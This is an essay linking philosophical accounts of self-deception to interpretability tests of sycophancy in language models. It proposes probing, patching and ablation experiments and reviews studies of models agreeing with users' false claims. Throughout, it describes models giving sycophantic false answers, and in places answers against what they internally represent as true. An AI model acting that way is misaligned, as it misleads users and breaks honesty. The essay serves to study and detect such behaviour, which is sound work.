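# Telling intentional from merely motivated self-deception by looking inside language models

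## The two accounts of self-deception, and sycophancy in language models

Self-deception is, roughly, believing something false against good evidence because of a wish or a fear. Philosophers disagree about how it happens. Intentionalists hold that self-deceivers bring about or sustain their own false belief on purpose. Deflationists hold that it is enough for a motive to bias how people treat evidence, and that self-deception requires neither a plan to deceive nor a second, true belief. The dispute is hard to settle in people, because both sides can usually explain the same behaviour. Language models offer another way to study it, because they sometimes agree with a user's false claim on a question they otherwise answer correctly, and researchers can read and alter the internal states that lead to the answer.

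The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* includes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele about parents whose son is charged with treason. They fervently hope that he is innocent. Suppose that he is guilty, and that they come to believe he is innocent despite having strong evidence of his guilt.

On an intentionalist's account, the parents at some point saw where the evidence pointed and believed, or very nearly believed, that their son had done it. They could not bear the thought, so they deliberately tried to get rid of it. They stopped reading reports of the trial, sought out people who would vouch for him and went back over his childhood for signs of loyalty. On a deflationist's account, they do the same things but never come to believe he is guilty. Their hope makes favourable facts stand out and unfavourable ones look doubtful, and they end up convinced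 without having meant to convince themselves.

### Intentionalist accounts

Intentionalists traditionally model self-deception on lying to another person. A liar believes that a proposition, p, is false and deliberately gets somebody else to believe it. In self-deception, one person is both the liar and the person lied to. Donald Davidson developed the best-known version of this idea in the 1980s. In his version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains, the belief that p is false motivates the person to acquire and maintain the belief that p is true. The parents would have no reason to talk themselves into believing their son was innocent unless they had seen that he was probably guilty. They still have that reason after they come to believe he is innocent, so the true belief helps to cause the false one and then helps to sustain it.

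Being in such a state seems impossible, because nobody can consciously believe p and its opposite at the same time (the "static" puzzle). It also seems impossible to put oneself in that state, because a trick is unlikely to work on someone who knows they are playing it (the "dynamic" puzzle).

Davidson's answer was to divide the mind. A person can believe p and also believe not-p, as long as the two beliefs stay apart, without believing the single contradictory proposition "p and not-p". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson's comparison with a brain suffering from "a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy". Davidson denied that the division creates two agents, but David Pears, who defended a related view, was sometimes willing to treat the deceiving part as something like an agent in its own right. Both versions avoid inconsistency by adding a good deal of structure to the mind,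 and even most intentionalists now agree that an explanation should use only divisions that ordinary, honest thinking already requires.

William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez hold that self-deception is intentional but does not require contradictory beliefs. According to the 2016 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they think self-deceivers need only intend to make themselves believe p, which they would not otherwise have come to believe. Self-deceivers may start with no opinion about p, or with evidence too weak to justify one. In a commentary on Mele's *Real self-deception* (1997), Bermúdez adds that the intention can simply be to believe p whether or not it is true. The parents' aim would then be "let us believe he is innocent", which does not refer to his guilt.

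Talbott distinguishes self-deceivers from other people by their preferences. Self-deceivers most want to believe p if p is true, and next to believe p even if it is false. People who are not self-deceived share the first preference but rank believing p when it is false last. Talbott (1997), in *Does self-deception involve intentional biasing?*, concludes that self-deceivers intentionally bias their own thinking without intentionally deceiving themselves. One of Talbott's reasons is that blind mechanisms could hardly produce behaviour as well adapted to its end as self-deceivers' behaviour is.

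### Mele's deflationary account

Mele thinks the puzzles come from the comparison with lying, and drops it. To deceive can simply mean to cause a false belief, which people often do by accident. In place of a definition Mele offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for entering self-deception in acquiring a belief that p. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, restates them, and in slightly plainer words they are:

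1. The belief that the person acquires is false.
2. The person treats data that bear on p, or seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The data that the person has at the time support not-p better than p.

The fourth condition concerns the evidence people have, but does not require them to notice which conclusion that evidence supports. None of the four conditions mentions an intention or a true belief.

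Mele's explanation relies mostly on the second condition, and he lists several ways in which a desire can bias people. The parents might explain away an incriminating letter that they would find damning if a stranger were accused. They might even count it in their son's favour, reasoning that a real spy would have been more careful. They might dwell on his medals and pay little attention to his bank statements, or search hard for witnesses to his character without looking for any to his movements. Psychologists also know of "cold" biases, which need no motive. For example, people give vivid facts more weight than dull ones, and when they test a hypothesis they look mainly for confirmation. Nobody plans these biases, but Mele suggests that a desire can trigger them, for example by making welcome facts more vivid or by affecting which hypothesis a person thinks of testing.

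An experiment by Ziva Kunda supports the general idea. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the claim less convincing than everyone else did. In a version where the danger was modest, heavy and light drinkers no longer differed, as one would expect if the threat was producing the doubt. The effect is small, though. Lynch (2012), in *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception*, points out that the threatened women averaged about 3 on a six-point scale of conviction and the others about 3.5. Because this is a shift in confidence, well short of one group believing what the other denies, he argues that deflationists should speak of unwarranted degrees of conviction.

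Bermúdez's main objection is that people want many things to be true without becoming biased about them, so desire alone cannot explain why bias sets in when it does. Bermúdez thinks the difference is an intention. Mele's reply draws on work about how people test everyday hypotheses. The evidence they require before accepting a claim depends on how much they would mind being wrong. For the parents, wrongly believing their son guilty would be a disaster, while wrongly believing him innocent would do them little harm, so they need little evidence to believe he is innocent. His CIA colleagues might also like him to be innocent, but wrongly believing that would be dangerous for them, so they require more evidence. Bermúdez answered that people often have a low threshold for accepting a belief and still do not deceive themselves into it.

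Mele also argues against positing an intention at all. If a person intends to deceive himself on one occasion and not on another, some further difference between the occasions must explain why the intention formed. That difference might explain the bias just as well directly, without the intention. Selectivity is therefore weak evidence for an intention, though the argument does not rule one out.

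### Lynch's middle position

Lynch (2017) argues in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception* that self-deceivers' own intentional actions lead to their false beliefs, even though they don't intend to deceive themselves. The two camps can make it seem that self-deceivers must be either plotters or victims of their own psychology. Lynch argues that this confuses whether they intend the deception with whether their intentional actions lead to the false belief.

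The evidence comes from a repeat of Kunda's experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken. They planted flaws in four research reports, three supporting the link between caffeine and the disease and one opposing it. A memory test showed that women who drank between two and seven cups of coffee a day read the threatening reports as closely as the reassuring one, so they had not protected themselves by skimming. But compared with women who drank no coffee, they listed more weaknesses in the threatening reports and fewer in the reassuring one.

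Finding faults like this takes searching, and people who search for something intend, or at least hope, to find it. So Lynch thinks the coffee drinkers intend to find whatever is wrong with the unwelcome evidence. This isn't underhand, and they can know they are doing it. They end up biased because they are so keen to find reassurance that they neglect to check it, and this neglect need not be intentional. They also aren't trying to manage their own beliefs. They want to know that caffeine is safe, just as the parents want to know that their son is innocent, and they look for whatever would reassure them.

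Lynch's main example is the case of Sharon Collins, whom an Irish court jailed in 2008 for conspiring to have her wealthy partner, PJ Howard, and his two sons killed. The evidence included emails, phone records and a money transfer. Howard gave evidence in her defence and paid private investigators to support her appeal. Lynch takes his willingness to risk money and reputation on her story as a sign that he really believed it, and sees no reason to suppose that he secretly believed the opposite.

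### Whether self-deceivers must keep track of the truth

The intentionalist account seems to require that self-deceivers grasp the truth, because avoiding something on purpose normally requires knowing where it is. Davidson held that self-deceivers must be aware that their evidence favours the unwelcome conclusion, because otherwise they would see no threat and have no reason to treat the evidence unfairly. In their commentary on Mele, the psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur similarly ask how people could know when to stop thinking about a painful subject without some recognition of where their thoughts were heading. Griffioen (2010), in *The irrational project*, describes an imaginary neurologist who has the early signs of Parkinson's disease, attributes them to stress and avoids discussing them with colleagues. One might think that only someone who half knew the diagnosis would avoid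 the people able to make it.

Mele answers that a piece of evidence can threaten someone who has no view about where the evidence as a whole points. The parents can flinch from the incriminating letter without having concluded that their son is guilty, or even that the case against him is the stronger one. Deflationists therefore need to assume some sensitivity to the truth, because a desire cannot favour welcome facts unless something in the person distinguishes them from unwelcome ones, but they need not assume that a correct, suppressed overall verdict guides the self-deception.

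A person who seems to have hidden knowledge may also merely suspect the truth. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* (1998), Mele considers a woman who believes her husband is faithful but has grown cool towards him and keeps asking where he has been. Her conduct makes sense if she thinks there is a fair chance she is wrong, even if she does not believe, "at any level", that he is having an affair. Mele later proposed adding to the four conditions a conscious belief that there is a significant chance that p is false, which a person can hold while still believing p.

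Among intentionalists, Davidson is the most firmly committed to the claim that self-deceivers track the truth. Someone who intends to believe p whether or not it is true doesn't need to find out that p is false, so a self-deceiver with no grasp of the truth would be a counterexample to Davidson's account but not to Bermúdez's. Finding that a self-deceiver also holds the true belief would not refute Mele, who allows that people may hold conflicting beliefs and denies only that such beliefs are needed to explain ordinary self-deception. Davidson and Mele differ most sharply over whether the true belief helps produce the false one.

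### Sycophantic answers as a test case

Psychologists have tried to detect the hidden belief directly. Gur and Sackeim played people recordings of voices, and some listeners wrongly denied that a voice was their own while showing the kind of skin response that goes with recognising it. The experimenters took the response as a sign of a second, true belief. Mele objected that it may take less for the body to react to a familiar voice than for the person to form a belief about it, and that another team had found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. Sackeim and Gur complained in turn that if only a person's own report can count as evidence of belief, nobody could ever test for an unconscious one. Both sides have a point, and the experiment could not settle the dispute. It showed that a response accompanied the denial, but the experimenters could not remove whatever caused the response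 to see whether the denial depended on it.

A language model would give them the means. Suppose a model is asked which planet goes round the Sun in the shortest time, (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Earth or (D) Mars. Given the question alone, it reliably answers B, which is correct. When the user adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Venus", it answers A. This answer is sycophantic, meaning that it is false and agrees with or yields to the user on a question the model answers correctly without that pressure. The pressure here is a stated opinion, in which the user names or describes the wrong answer they favour. It can also be pushback without an alternative, in which the user only doubts the model's answer ("Are you sure?").

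Such answers resemble the parents' case, but in a form that researchers can control. The model's answer to the plain question shows that it can produce the truth. The user's remark pushes the model away from that truth, and researchers can add or remove the remark without changing any other word. The model answers with a letter that is either right or wrong. Mele's rough test for motivated bias in people, which Lynch discusses, is to give the same evidence to impartial people of similar ability and see whether most of them reach the opposite conclusion. Perfectly matched people are hard to find, but researchers can get an exact match by running the same model with and without the user's remark.

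A sycophantic answer is only a candidate for self-deception. The model might give the user's answer while its internal states still favour the correct one, which would be closer to lying or flattery. It might also treat the user's remark as evidence, as a sensible person often would. And it is debatable whether a trained tendency to agree is anything like a parent's hope. Showing that the answer is a case of self-deception takes evidence about how the model arrived at it.

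### Terms for the inside of a model

These models, called transformers, read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. They do this in a sequence of processing steps called layers, often several dozen of them. The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations.

At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so early layers pass their results to later ones mainly through this stream. An attention head is a component within a layer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. In the planet example, a head might bring the user's "Venus" to the position where the model is about to give its letter.

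After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If A's logit is 2 higher than B's, the model is e² (about seven) times as likely to produce A as B. The logit lens applies this final conversion to the residual stream after a middle layer, which roughly shows which answer is ahead at that depth. For example, it might show B ahead in the first two-thirds of the layers and A ahead after that. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, where the model may hold information in a form that the final conversion cannot decode.

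A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as which answer is correct, from a model's activations. They often score it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene on the model's internals. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run and see whether the output changes. For example, they might insert an activation from the plain planet question into the run where the user favours Venus. If the answer returns to B, that activation carried something that can decide between the two answers. In ablation, they remove a component, or a direction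 in the activations along which some property varies, usually by setting it to zero, to find out what depended on it.

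## What each account predicts inside a model

Davidson and Mele disagree over whether the true belief helps to produce the false one, so finding the correct answer in a model's activations does little to show which of them is right. Researchers also have to change or remove that information and see whether the model's stated answer changes.

### Gur and Sackeim's voice study

In their 1979 voice-recognition study, *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim set a demanding standard for self-deception, which Mele quotes. Self-deceivers must hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time and be unaware of one of them, and a motive must explain which one they are unaware of.

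Participants read the same passage aloud, and the experimenters cut the recordings into short pieces and mixed the voices on one tape. The participants then listened to the tape and said which pieces were in their own voice, while a machine measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat. This response is normally about twice as large for a person's own voice as for somebody else's. In experiments of this type, according to the University of Texas' *The Evolution of Self-Deceit*, the skin response almost always identified a person's own voice correctly, although some listeners denied that the voice was theirs.

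Mele replies that a bodily response need not be a belief. It could instead reflect a "sub-doxastic" sensitivity, his term for one that falls short of belief. He accepts that physiological tests can in principle provide evidence of belief, and objects only to what Gur and Sackeim inferred from theirs.

In *Voice recognition and self-deception*, Gibbins and Douglas (1985) reported similar results with voices other than the listener's own and argued that this weakened the case for self-deception. It is hard to see what motive people would have for hiding a friend's voice from themselves. Sackeim and Gur replied that they had varied people's motives in other experiments, but Gibbins and Douglas thought those results had plausible alternative explanations too.

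PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception* describes a later experiment in which people sweated most when they lied about their performance, least when they told the truth, and somewhere in between when they were unsure how well they had done. The in-between response looks more like doubt than a second, hidden belief.

A probe on a model's activations is open to similar objections. It may detect how familiar an answer is, or a signal of the truth too weak to count as belief.

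### From the accounts to three patterns

If a model deceived itself in the way Davidson describes, it would need the correct answer in some usable form while it was settling on the false one. Its activations should therefore contain a truth signal, meaning information about the correct answer that a probe can decode. Finding such a signal would not settle whether it amounts to a belief.

Mele's account also allows for a truth signal, so the next step is to test what the signal does. If the truth helps produce the false answer, removing the signal should make the model worse at avoiding the correct answer. Altering the signal so that it marks a different option as correct should make the model start to avoid that option instead. This second test helps because removing almost any part of a model can damage it, and a damaged model may change its answers for reasons unrelated to the truth. A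 model that passes both tests shows the pattern of truth as guide.

Mele's account leads to two other patterns, because Mele distinguishes between biasing evidence that people already have and controlling which evidence they get. The parents of the accused spy do the first when they explain away the incriminating letter. The letter still affects their judgment, but their hope outweighs it. Similarly, a model's truth signal might push towards the correct answer but be outweighed by a stronger push from elsewhere, which is truth as competitor. The parents do the second when they stop reading reports of the trial, so the reports can't affect their judgment. In the same way, pressure might stop the correct answer from forming where the model settles its output, which is truth not retrieved.

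The comparison with people is loose, because a model receives its whole prompt at once and can't decline to read part of it. But it still has to retrieve facts it learned in training, and it can fail at more than one stage. Griffioen makes a similar point about the neurologist with early signs of Parkinson's disease, who might not treat his tremor as evidence, or might treat it as evidence but not conclude that he has the disease. In the planet example, a model might fail to retrieve the fact that Mercury is nearest the Sun, or it might retrieve that fact but not infer that Mercury has the shortest year. A probe for the intermediate fact could show which had happened.

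The fourth test in the table concerns the pressure signal, the activations through which the user's remark affects the answer.

| Test | Truth as guide | Truth as competitor | Truth not retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the correct answer with a probe as the model answers | Works | Works | Fails at that point, though it may work earlier |
| Removing the truth signal | The model gives the correct answer more often | The model gives false answers more often | Little changes |
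| Altering the truth signal so that it marks another option | The model avoids that option | The model gives that option more often | There is no signal to alter |
| Removing the pressure signal | The correct answer returns | The correct answer returns | The correct answer returns if the removal comes early enough |

Removing the truth signal and altering it both test whether it guides the wrong answer or competes with it. Removing the pressure signal mainly confirms that the user's remark caused the error. The timing of that removal can also be informative, because removing the signal late cannot repair retrieval that has already failed but can restore a correct answer that was being outweighed.

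A probe may also find the correct answer in a model whose output doesn't change when researchers remove that information. This result fits none of the three patterns. The information may be unused, as Bermúdez thinks some human beliefs are. He argues that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs because ordinary limits on searching memory keep the person from ever considering them together.

### The planet question under each pattern

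In another version of the planet question, the options for the shortest trip round the Sun are (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Earth and (D) Mars. This time the user names no planet and says only, "I'm convinced that the textbook answer is wrong," so the model can't just repeat the user's choice. The numbers that follow are invented.

Let the logit of each option be p + wt, where t is 1 for the option that the truth signal marks and 0 for the others, w is how much the signal adds to the marked option's logit, and p is any contribution from elsewhere. For the question alone, every p is 0 and w is 4.6. Mercury is then about 99 times (e^4.6) as likely as each other planet, so its probability is 97%.

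Under truth as guide, the user's remark reverses the effect of the signal, so w becomes −3.5. The model now uses its information about the right answer to make that answer less likely, and the probability of Mercury falls to 1%.

Under truth as competitor, w stays at 4.6. Suppose the remark makes the model rely on the true but misleading fact that Venus is the hottest planet, and that this adds 5.7 to the logit for Venus. The logit for Venus is then 1.1 higher than the logit for Mercury, which makes Venus three times as likely as Mercury.

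Under truth not retrieved, the remark leaves t at 0 for every option. With no other push, the model can only guess.

The next table gives the resulting probabilities, rounded to whole percentages, in the order Venus / Mercury / Earth / Mars.

| Invented case | Truth as guide | Truth as competitor | Truth not retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1 / 97 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 97 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 97 / 1 / 1 |
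| With the user's remark | 33 / 1 / 33 / 33 | 75 / 25 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| With the remark, after removing the truth signal | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 99 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| With the remark, after altering the truth signal to mark Mars | 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 75 / 0 / 0 / 25 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| With the remark, after removing the pressure signal | 1 / 97 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 97 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 97 / 1 / 1 |

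Removing the signal from a guide raises how often it picks Mercury, the right planet, from 1% to 25%. Without the information about which planet to avoid, it picks Mercury by chance a quarter of the time. Removing the signal from a competitor lowers the rate from 25% to almost zero, because the signal was the only thing still favouring Mercury.

It helps to make the same removal when the model sees only the question. This should lower Mercury from 97% to 25% whichever pattern the model shows under pressure. If it doesn't, researchers haven't really removed the truth. A guide then has an unusual signature, because the same removal makes the model less accurate without the user's remark and more accurate with it.

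If the model has not retrieved the truth, researchers can try inserting it. Patching in activations from the plain run should bring Mercury back, and inserting a signal that marks Mars should make the model answer Mars.

A model's answers alone can't show whether it is using the truth to avoid correct answers. Guessing would get a quarter of four-option questions right, so a score of only 1% could mean that the model identifies the correct answer and avoids it. But a strong enough push towards a wrong answer, such as Venus, would also reduce the correct answer, Mercury, to 1% without the model using the truth in this way.

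A real model is unlikely to be this simple. Some attention heads might use the signal for the correct answer to make that answer less likely, while others use it to make the answer more likely. Removing the signal everywhere would show only the net effect, so if the two roughly cancelled out, the signal would appear to have no effect. Researchers would have to remove it from one component at a time to see what each one does with it.

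### Fair tests

If the user had instead said, "I'm fairly sure it's Venus," the model could agree just by finding the planet the user named and repeating it. It wouldn't need to know that Mercury is right, or even that Venus is wrong.

Suppose, using the invented numbers, that the guide's w stays at −3.5, so the model is still marking Mercury down, and that the user's mention of Venus adds 5.7 to Venus's logit. The model then answers Venus 99.3% of the time, and 99.0% of the time after researchers remove the truth signal. The user's remark is enough to produce the false answer without that signal, so the researchers would probably conclude that the model made no use of the truth, although it did.

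The same is true of people. If a friend tells the parents that their son is innocent, they can agree without any idea of what he did. But suppose ten witnesses are willing to talk to them, one of whom saw the son hand over the documents, and nobody has told the parents which one. If they meet the other nine and keep finding reasons to put off that one, something in them must be sensitive to which witness threatens their belief that he is innocent.

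A test of truth as guide is therefore fair only if the pressure gives the model a reason to avoid the correct answer without revealing which answer that is. Describing the false answer is no better than naming it. If a user says "I think it's the second planet from the Sun", the model has to work out that this means Venus, but it still doesn't need to know that the correct answer is Mercury.

Pushback without an alternative comes closer, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" offers no false answer to copy. However, the model's first answer is still in the conversation. If that answer was Mercury, which is correct, the model can move away from the truth simply by changing its answer. One control is to give the model a wrong first answer, say Earth, and then express the same doubt. A model that abandons Earth as readily as Mercury is probably moving away from whatever it said last. A model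 that uses the truth to decide what to avoid should abandon Mercury more readily than Earth.

The remark about the textbook answer avoids both shortcuts, provided that the model hasn't answered yet. But the textbook answer is usually also the most familiar one, and a model could avoid it for that reason instead. Questions with a popular misconception would help separate the two explanations. If most people wrongly believed that Venus had the shortest year, researchers could see whether a remark against the true answer made the model avoid Mercury or Venus.

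When the user has named Venus, the test is unfair to Davidson's account mainly if removing the truth signal changes nothing. That result doesn't count against the account, because the model didn't need the truth in order to avoid it. If the model instead chooses Venus more often after the removal, that is good evidence that the truth was acting as a competitor in that case. It doesn't show how the model would behave where it had to find the truth in order to avoid it.

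### Intentions that lose track of the truth

If removing the truth signal made no difference in a fair test, this would count against Davidson's account of that case but not against Bermúdez's. A model that worked as Bermúdez describes would need to represent the answer it was aiming for, and removing the truth signal would not remove that aim. But a model that had merely failed to retrieve the truth could give the same results on every test of the truth signal. To distinguish the two, researchers would need evidence of the aim itself.

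People can also form a plan that depends on the truth and then forget it. Mele describes Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false and counts on forgetting that it is. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Mele accepts that Ike deceives himself intentionally.

The removal test would give different results for Ike at different times. Wiping his memory of the class when he rereads the diary would change nothing, because he has already forgotten the class and the false entry is enough to mislead him. Wiping it just before he wrote the entry would spoil the plan, because he would no longer know what to falsify, so the truth guided him only at the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case of an official who destroys the records of a crime, plants false ones and a year later sincerely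 believes she is innocent. Mark Johnston, a philosopher who opposes intentionalism, uses the term "autonomous means" for processes such as ordinary forgetting, which complete the deception after the person has stopped attending to the plan.

Mele thinks Ike is very different from ordinary self-deceivers, who don't consciously set out to fool themselves. Much self-deception also seems to happen too quickly to result from a plan that relies on forgetting. The Encyclopedia's example is a philosopher who remains convinced that her article is excellent while reading the accurate criticisms in a rejection letter.

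A model that replies with a single letter doesn't have weeks to forget the truth, as a person might, but it does have dozens of layers that run in order. The truth might influence the choice in a middle layer and be absent by the last one. A probe near the output would then fail to detect it, and removing it at a late layer would not change the choice. This is a reason to repeat the tests at several depths before concluding that the truth played no part.

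### True beliefs that Mele can allow

Finding a true belief wouldn't refute Mele either. In 1997 he challenged his critics to produce convincing evidence of a self-deceiver who believes both p and not-p. According to *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, Neil Levy answered in 2009 with anosognosia, a family of conditions in which patients apparently believe nothing is wrong with them but behave in ways that suggest some awareness of their illness. Even if Levy is right about these patients, Mele would lose little. He had already said that he would like to see such a case, and that it might support him indirectly by showing how much it differed from everyday self-deception.

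Mele uses an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky to show that an explanation can do without the second belief. Participants kept a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, then did it again. Between the two trials, Quattrone and Tversky told some participants that high tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that low tolerance was. Many participants shifted in the healthy direction, and most of those who did denied having tried. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele answers that the participants wanted good news about their hearts and believed that a shift would be good news, and that this was enough to produce the shift whether or not they had any belief about what they were doing.

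The removal test gives evidence about this claim about explanation. If the truth is a competitor, the model gives the false answer in spite of it, and Mele's account needs no change. It would be a much bigger problem for his account if the truth were a guide, especially across many everyday questions, because the false answers would then depend on what he says an explanation can leave out.

A strong truth signal might not help intentionalists as much as they would like. Lynch argues that people who know an unwelcome truth and avoid thinking about it are engaged in escapism rather than self-deception. On his view, the more firmly a model held the correct answer while giving the false one, the weaker the case that it had deceived itself.

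Truth as guide does not establish an intention either. Johnston accepts that self-deceivers hold the true belief, but thinks the anxiety it causes drives them away from it without their intending anything. Mele holds that doing something intentionally means aiming at it, so someone who punches a friend's arm on purpose may burst some capillaries without bursting them on purpose. A model in which training had simply reversed the effect of the truth signal would pass the removal and alteration tests, but it would be hard to argue that the model was aiming at anything.

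In his commentary on Mele, William Talbott counts an action as intentional if it responds to evidence and to reasoning about how to get what one wants, even if the process is unconscious. He is struck by how resourceful self-deceivers are in protecting a belief. Researchers could test for this resourcefulness, which a reversed signal lacks, by blocking the way a model usually avoids the correct answer. A model with something closer to an intention should find another way.

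## Choosing cases in which the model knows the answer

Suppose a model has never learned which planet has the shortest year. A user says, "I'm fairly sure it's Venus," and the model answers Venus because that was the only hint it had. The model had no knowledge of the correct answer that could have guided the false one or competed with it, so the case has no bearing on the dispute between Davidson and Mele.

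Such a case is also easy to misread. If the model happened to guess Mercury when it saw the question alone, its results would match the pattern of truth not retrieved, even though it didn't know the answer. Researchers therefore need to screen their questions before they look inside the model.

### The screening procedure

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, started with 2,476 four-option questions on science, medicine and engineering from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. They left out subjects such as mathematics, where the model would have to calculate in several steps. Each remaining question had to pass four screens, in this order:

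1. **Question alone.** The correct letter has the highest logit.
2. **Letters swapped.** The correct option and a wrong one exchange letters, while their texts stay in place. In the planet question, Venus would still come first but as (B), and Mercury second but as (A). The model must now prefer A to B. It has to pass this test with each of the three wrong options.
3. **Contents swapped.** The letters stay in place and the two texts change places, so that Mercury comes first, as (A). Again the model must follow the correct text in all three swaps.
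4. **Question with pressure.** The user states a wrong option as their opinion, and the model gives that option a higher logit than the correct one. One of the three wrong options is enough.

A model that merely favours the letter B fails both kinds of swap. A model that favours the second option passes the letter swap, because Mercury is still second, but fails the content swap.

The first three screens identify the questions that the model knows, and the sycophancy rate is the share of those that also pass the last screen. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the rate was 32.8%. That is something of a worst case, since a single wrong opinion about a randomly chosen option would usually flip fewer answers. Screening can also leave very few examples to study. When the pushback didn't suggest another answer, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it changed its answer on 0.8% of the questions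 it knew, which left 12 usable examples.

Chen and colleagues read the logits directly, so random sampling doesn't affect their measurements. A model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so it sometimes gives an answer other than the most probable one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two open models yes-or-no questions about a log they had just read. When the sampling settings allowed false answers, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some were false even when the model gave the true answer a higher probability. Researchers who see only a model's text should therefore ask each question several times with the user's remark and several times without it.

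### Lucky guesses

A model can pass the first screen by luck. Suppose it gets 70% of four-option questions right, and that it either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If k is the share it knows, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.70, so k = 0.60.

Of every 100 questions, the model knows the answer to 60 and guesses on the other 40, getting a quarter of those right. So 10 of its 70 correct answers, or one in seven, are lucky guesses.

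Asking again removes most of these lucky guesses. If each guess is independent, the model guesses correctly twice in a row on 2.5% of all questions, and lucky guesses then make up 4% of the questions that pass. Asking three times lowers that share to about 1%. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between guessing and knowing with a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. Over three rounds, a model that is guessing might say Fairchild, Intel and IBM, while a model that knows the answer says Intel each time. The model that knows may still say AMD each time to a user who professes loyalty to AMD.

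Real guesses are not fully independent, though. If the model always gives its top-ranked answer, repeating the same prompt produces the same answer. Rewording the question is better, but a model with a fixed hunch about Mercury that happens to be right will pass however often researchers reword the question or swap the options. Suppose the model has a fixed hunch on half of the questions it doesn't know, and a quarter of these hunches are right. If researchers ask each question three times, luck still accounts for about 8% of the questions that pass. Some hunches are partial knowledge, which the know-or-guess model leaves out.

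Removing the answer options helps more, because a model that has to write the answer itself is unlikely to guess "Mercury" by chance. Chen and colleagues did this with quiz questions, using the model's next-best answer as the user's false opinion.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show that rewording still matters for the strongest models. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that people find easy. The best five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. But when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, they passed only 85.8% of the sets on average. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary facts, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed. If a model made errors at random on 3% of its answers, it would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. The models' 85.8%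 is higher because their errors cluster on particular questions, and repeated asking is a good way to find those questions.

Lucky guesses matter more once the user applies pressure, because pressure probably flips a guess more easily than a known answer. Suppose it flips 12 of the 60 known answers and 5 of the 10 guesses. Guesses then make up nearly 30% of the sycophantic answers, compared with about 14% of the correct answers before the pressure.

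### BrokenMath and proving the opposite

Results from mathematics fit this pattern. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, altered 501 problems from 2025 competitions so that each asked for a proof of something false. OpenAI's GPT-5, the least sycophantic of the eleven models they tested, produced a bogus proof 28.5% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, did so 55.5% of the time.

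Petrov and colleagues also gave the models the original problems. On the proof-style ones, GPT-5 went along with the false version in 20.8% of cases where it had solved the original and 47.2% where it had not. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 43.8% and 67.0%. Its overall rate on these problems was 63.5%, which implies that it had solved only about 15% of the originals and that roughly nine in ten of its sycophantic proofs were for problems it had not solved. A model may be able to recognize that a statement is false without being able to prove the true one, but that possibility is a weak basis for saying that the model knew the statement was false.

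Petrov and colleagues recognised that a model might sincerely believe the false theorem, so they asked Qwen3-4B to prove the negation of each one, which is true. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, and misunderstandings of the problem accounted for the rest. They concluded that the model's answers followed the user's belief rather than its own understanding.

The check shows that the prompt largely decides which side the model argues, and that the model isn't too committed to the false theorem to argue against it. But the model may just be following instructions, like a barrister who argues for whichever side hires her, so its arguments don't show what it believes. The model also only had to attempt the proof, which it could do without knowing that the conclusion is true.

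Qwen3-4B tried to prove 97.7% of the true statements and 55.5% of the false ones, so it has some ability to tell them apart. But that ability shows up in the problems where it didn't try to prove the false version, and those aren't the sycophantic cases. The percentages add up to 153.2%, so on at least 53% of the problems it tried to prove both the theorem and its negation. Its behaviour on those problems doesn't indicate which of the two it took to be true. A better check would present each statement without endorsing it and ask, in several wordings, whether it is true.

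### Whether the prompt changes the belief

Even a neutral question shows only what the model answers when it isn't under pressure. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute built a test for lie detectors from questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They took the correct answer as evidence of belief, but warned that some prompts, such as those asking for role-play, may lead the model to sincerely believe the false answer. By their definition, a model lies only if it knows the correct answer in the same context in which it gives the false one.

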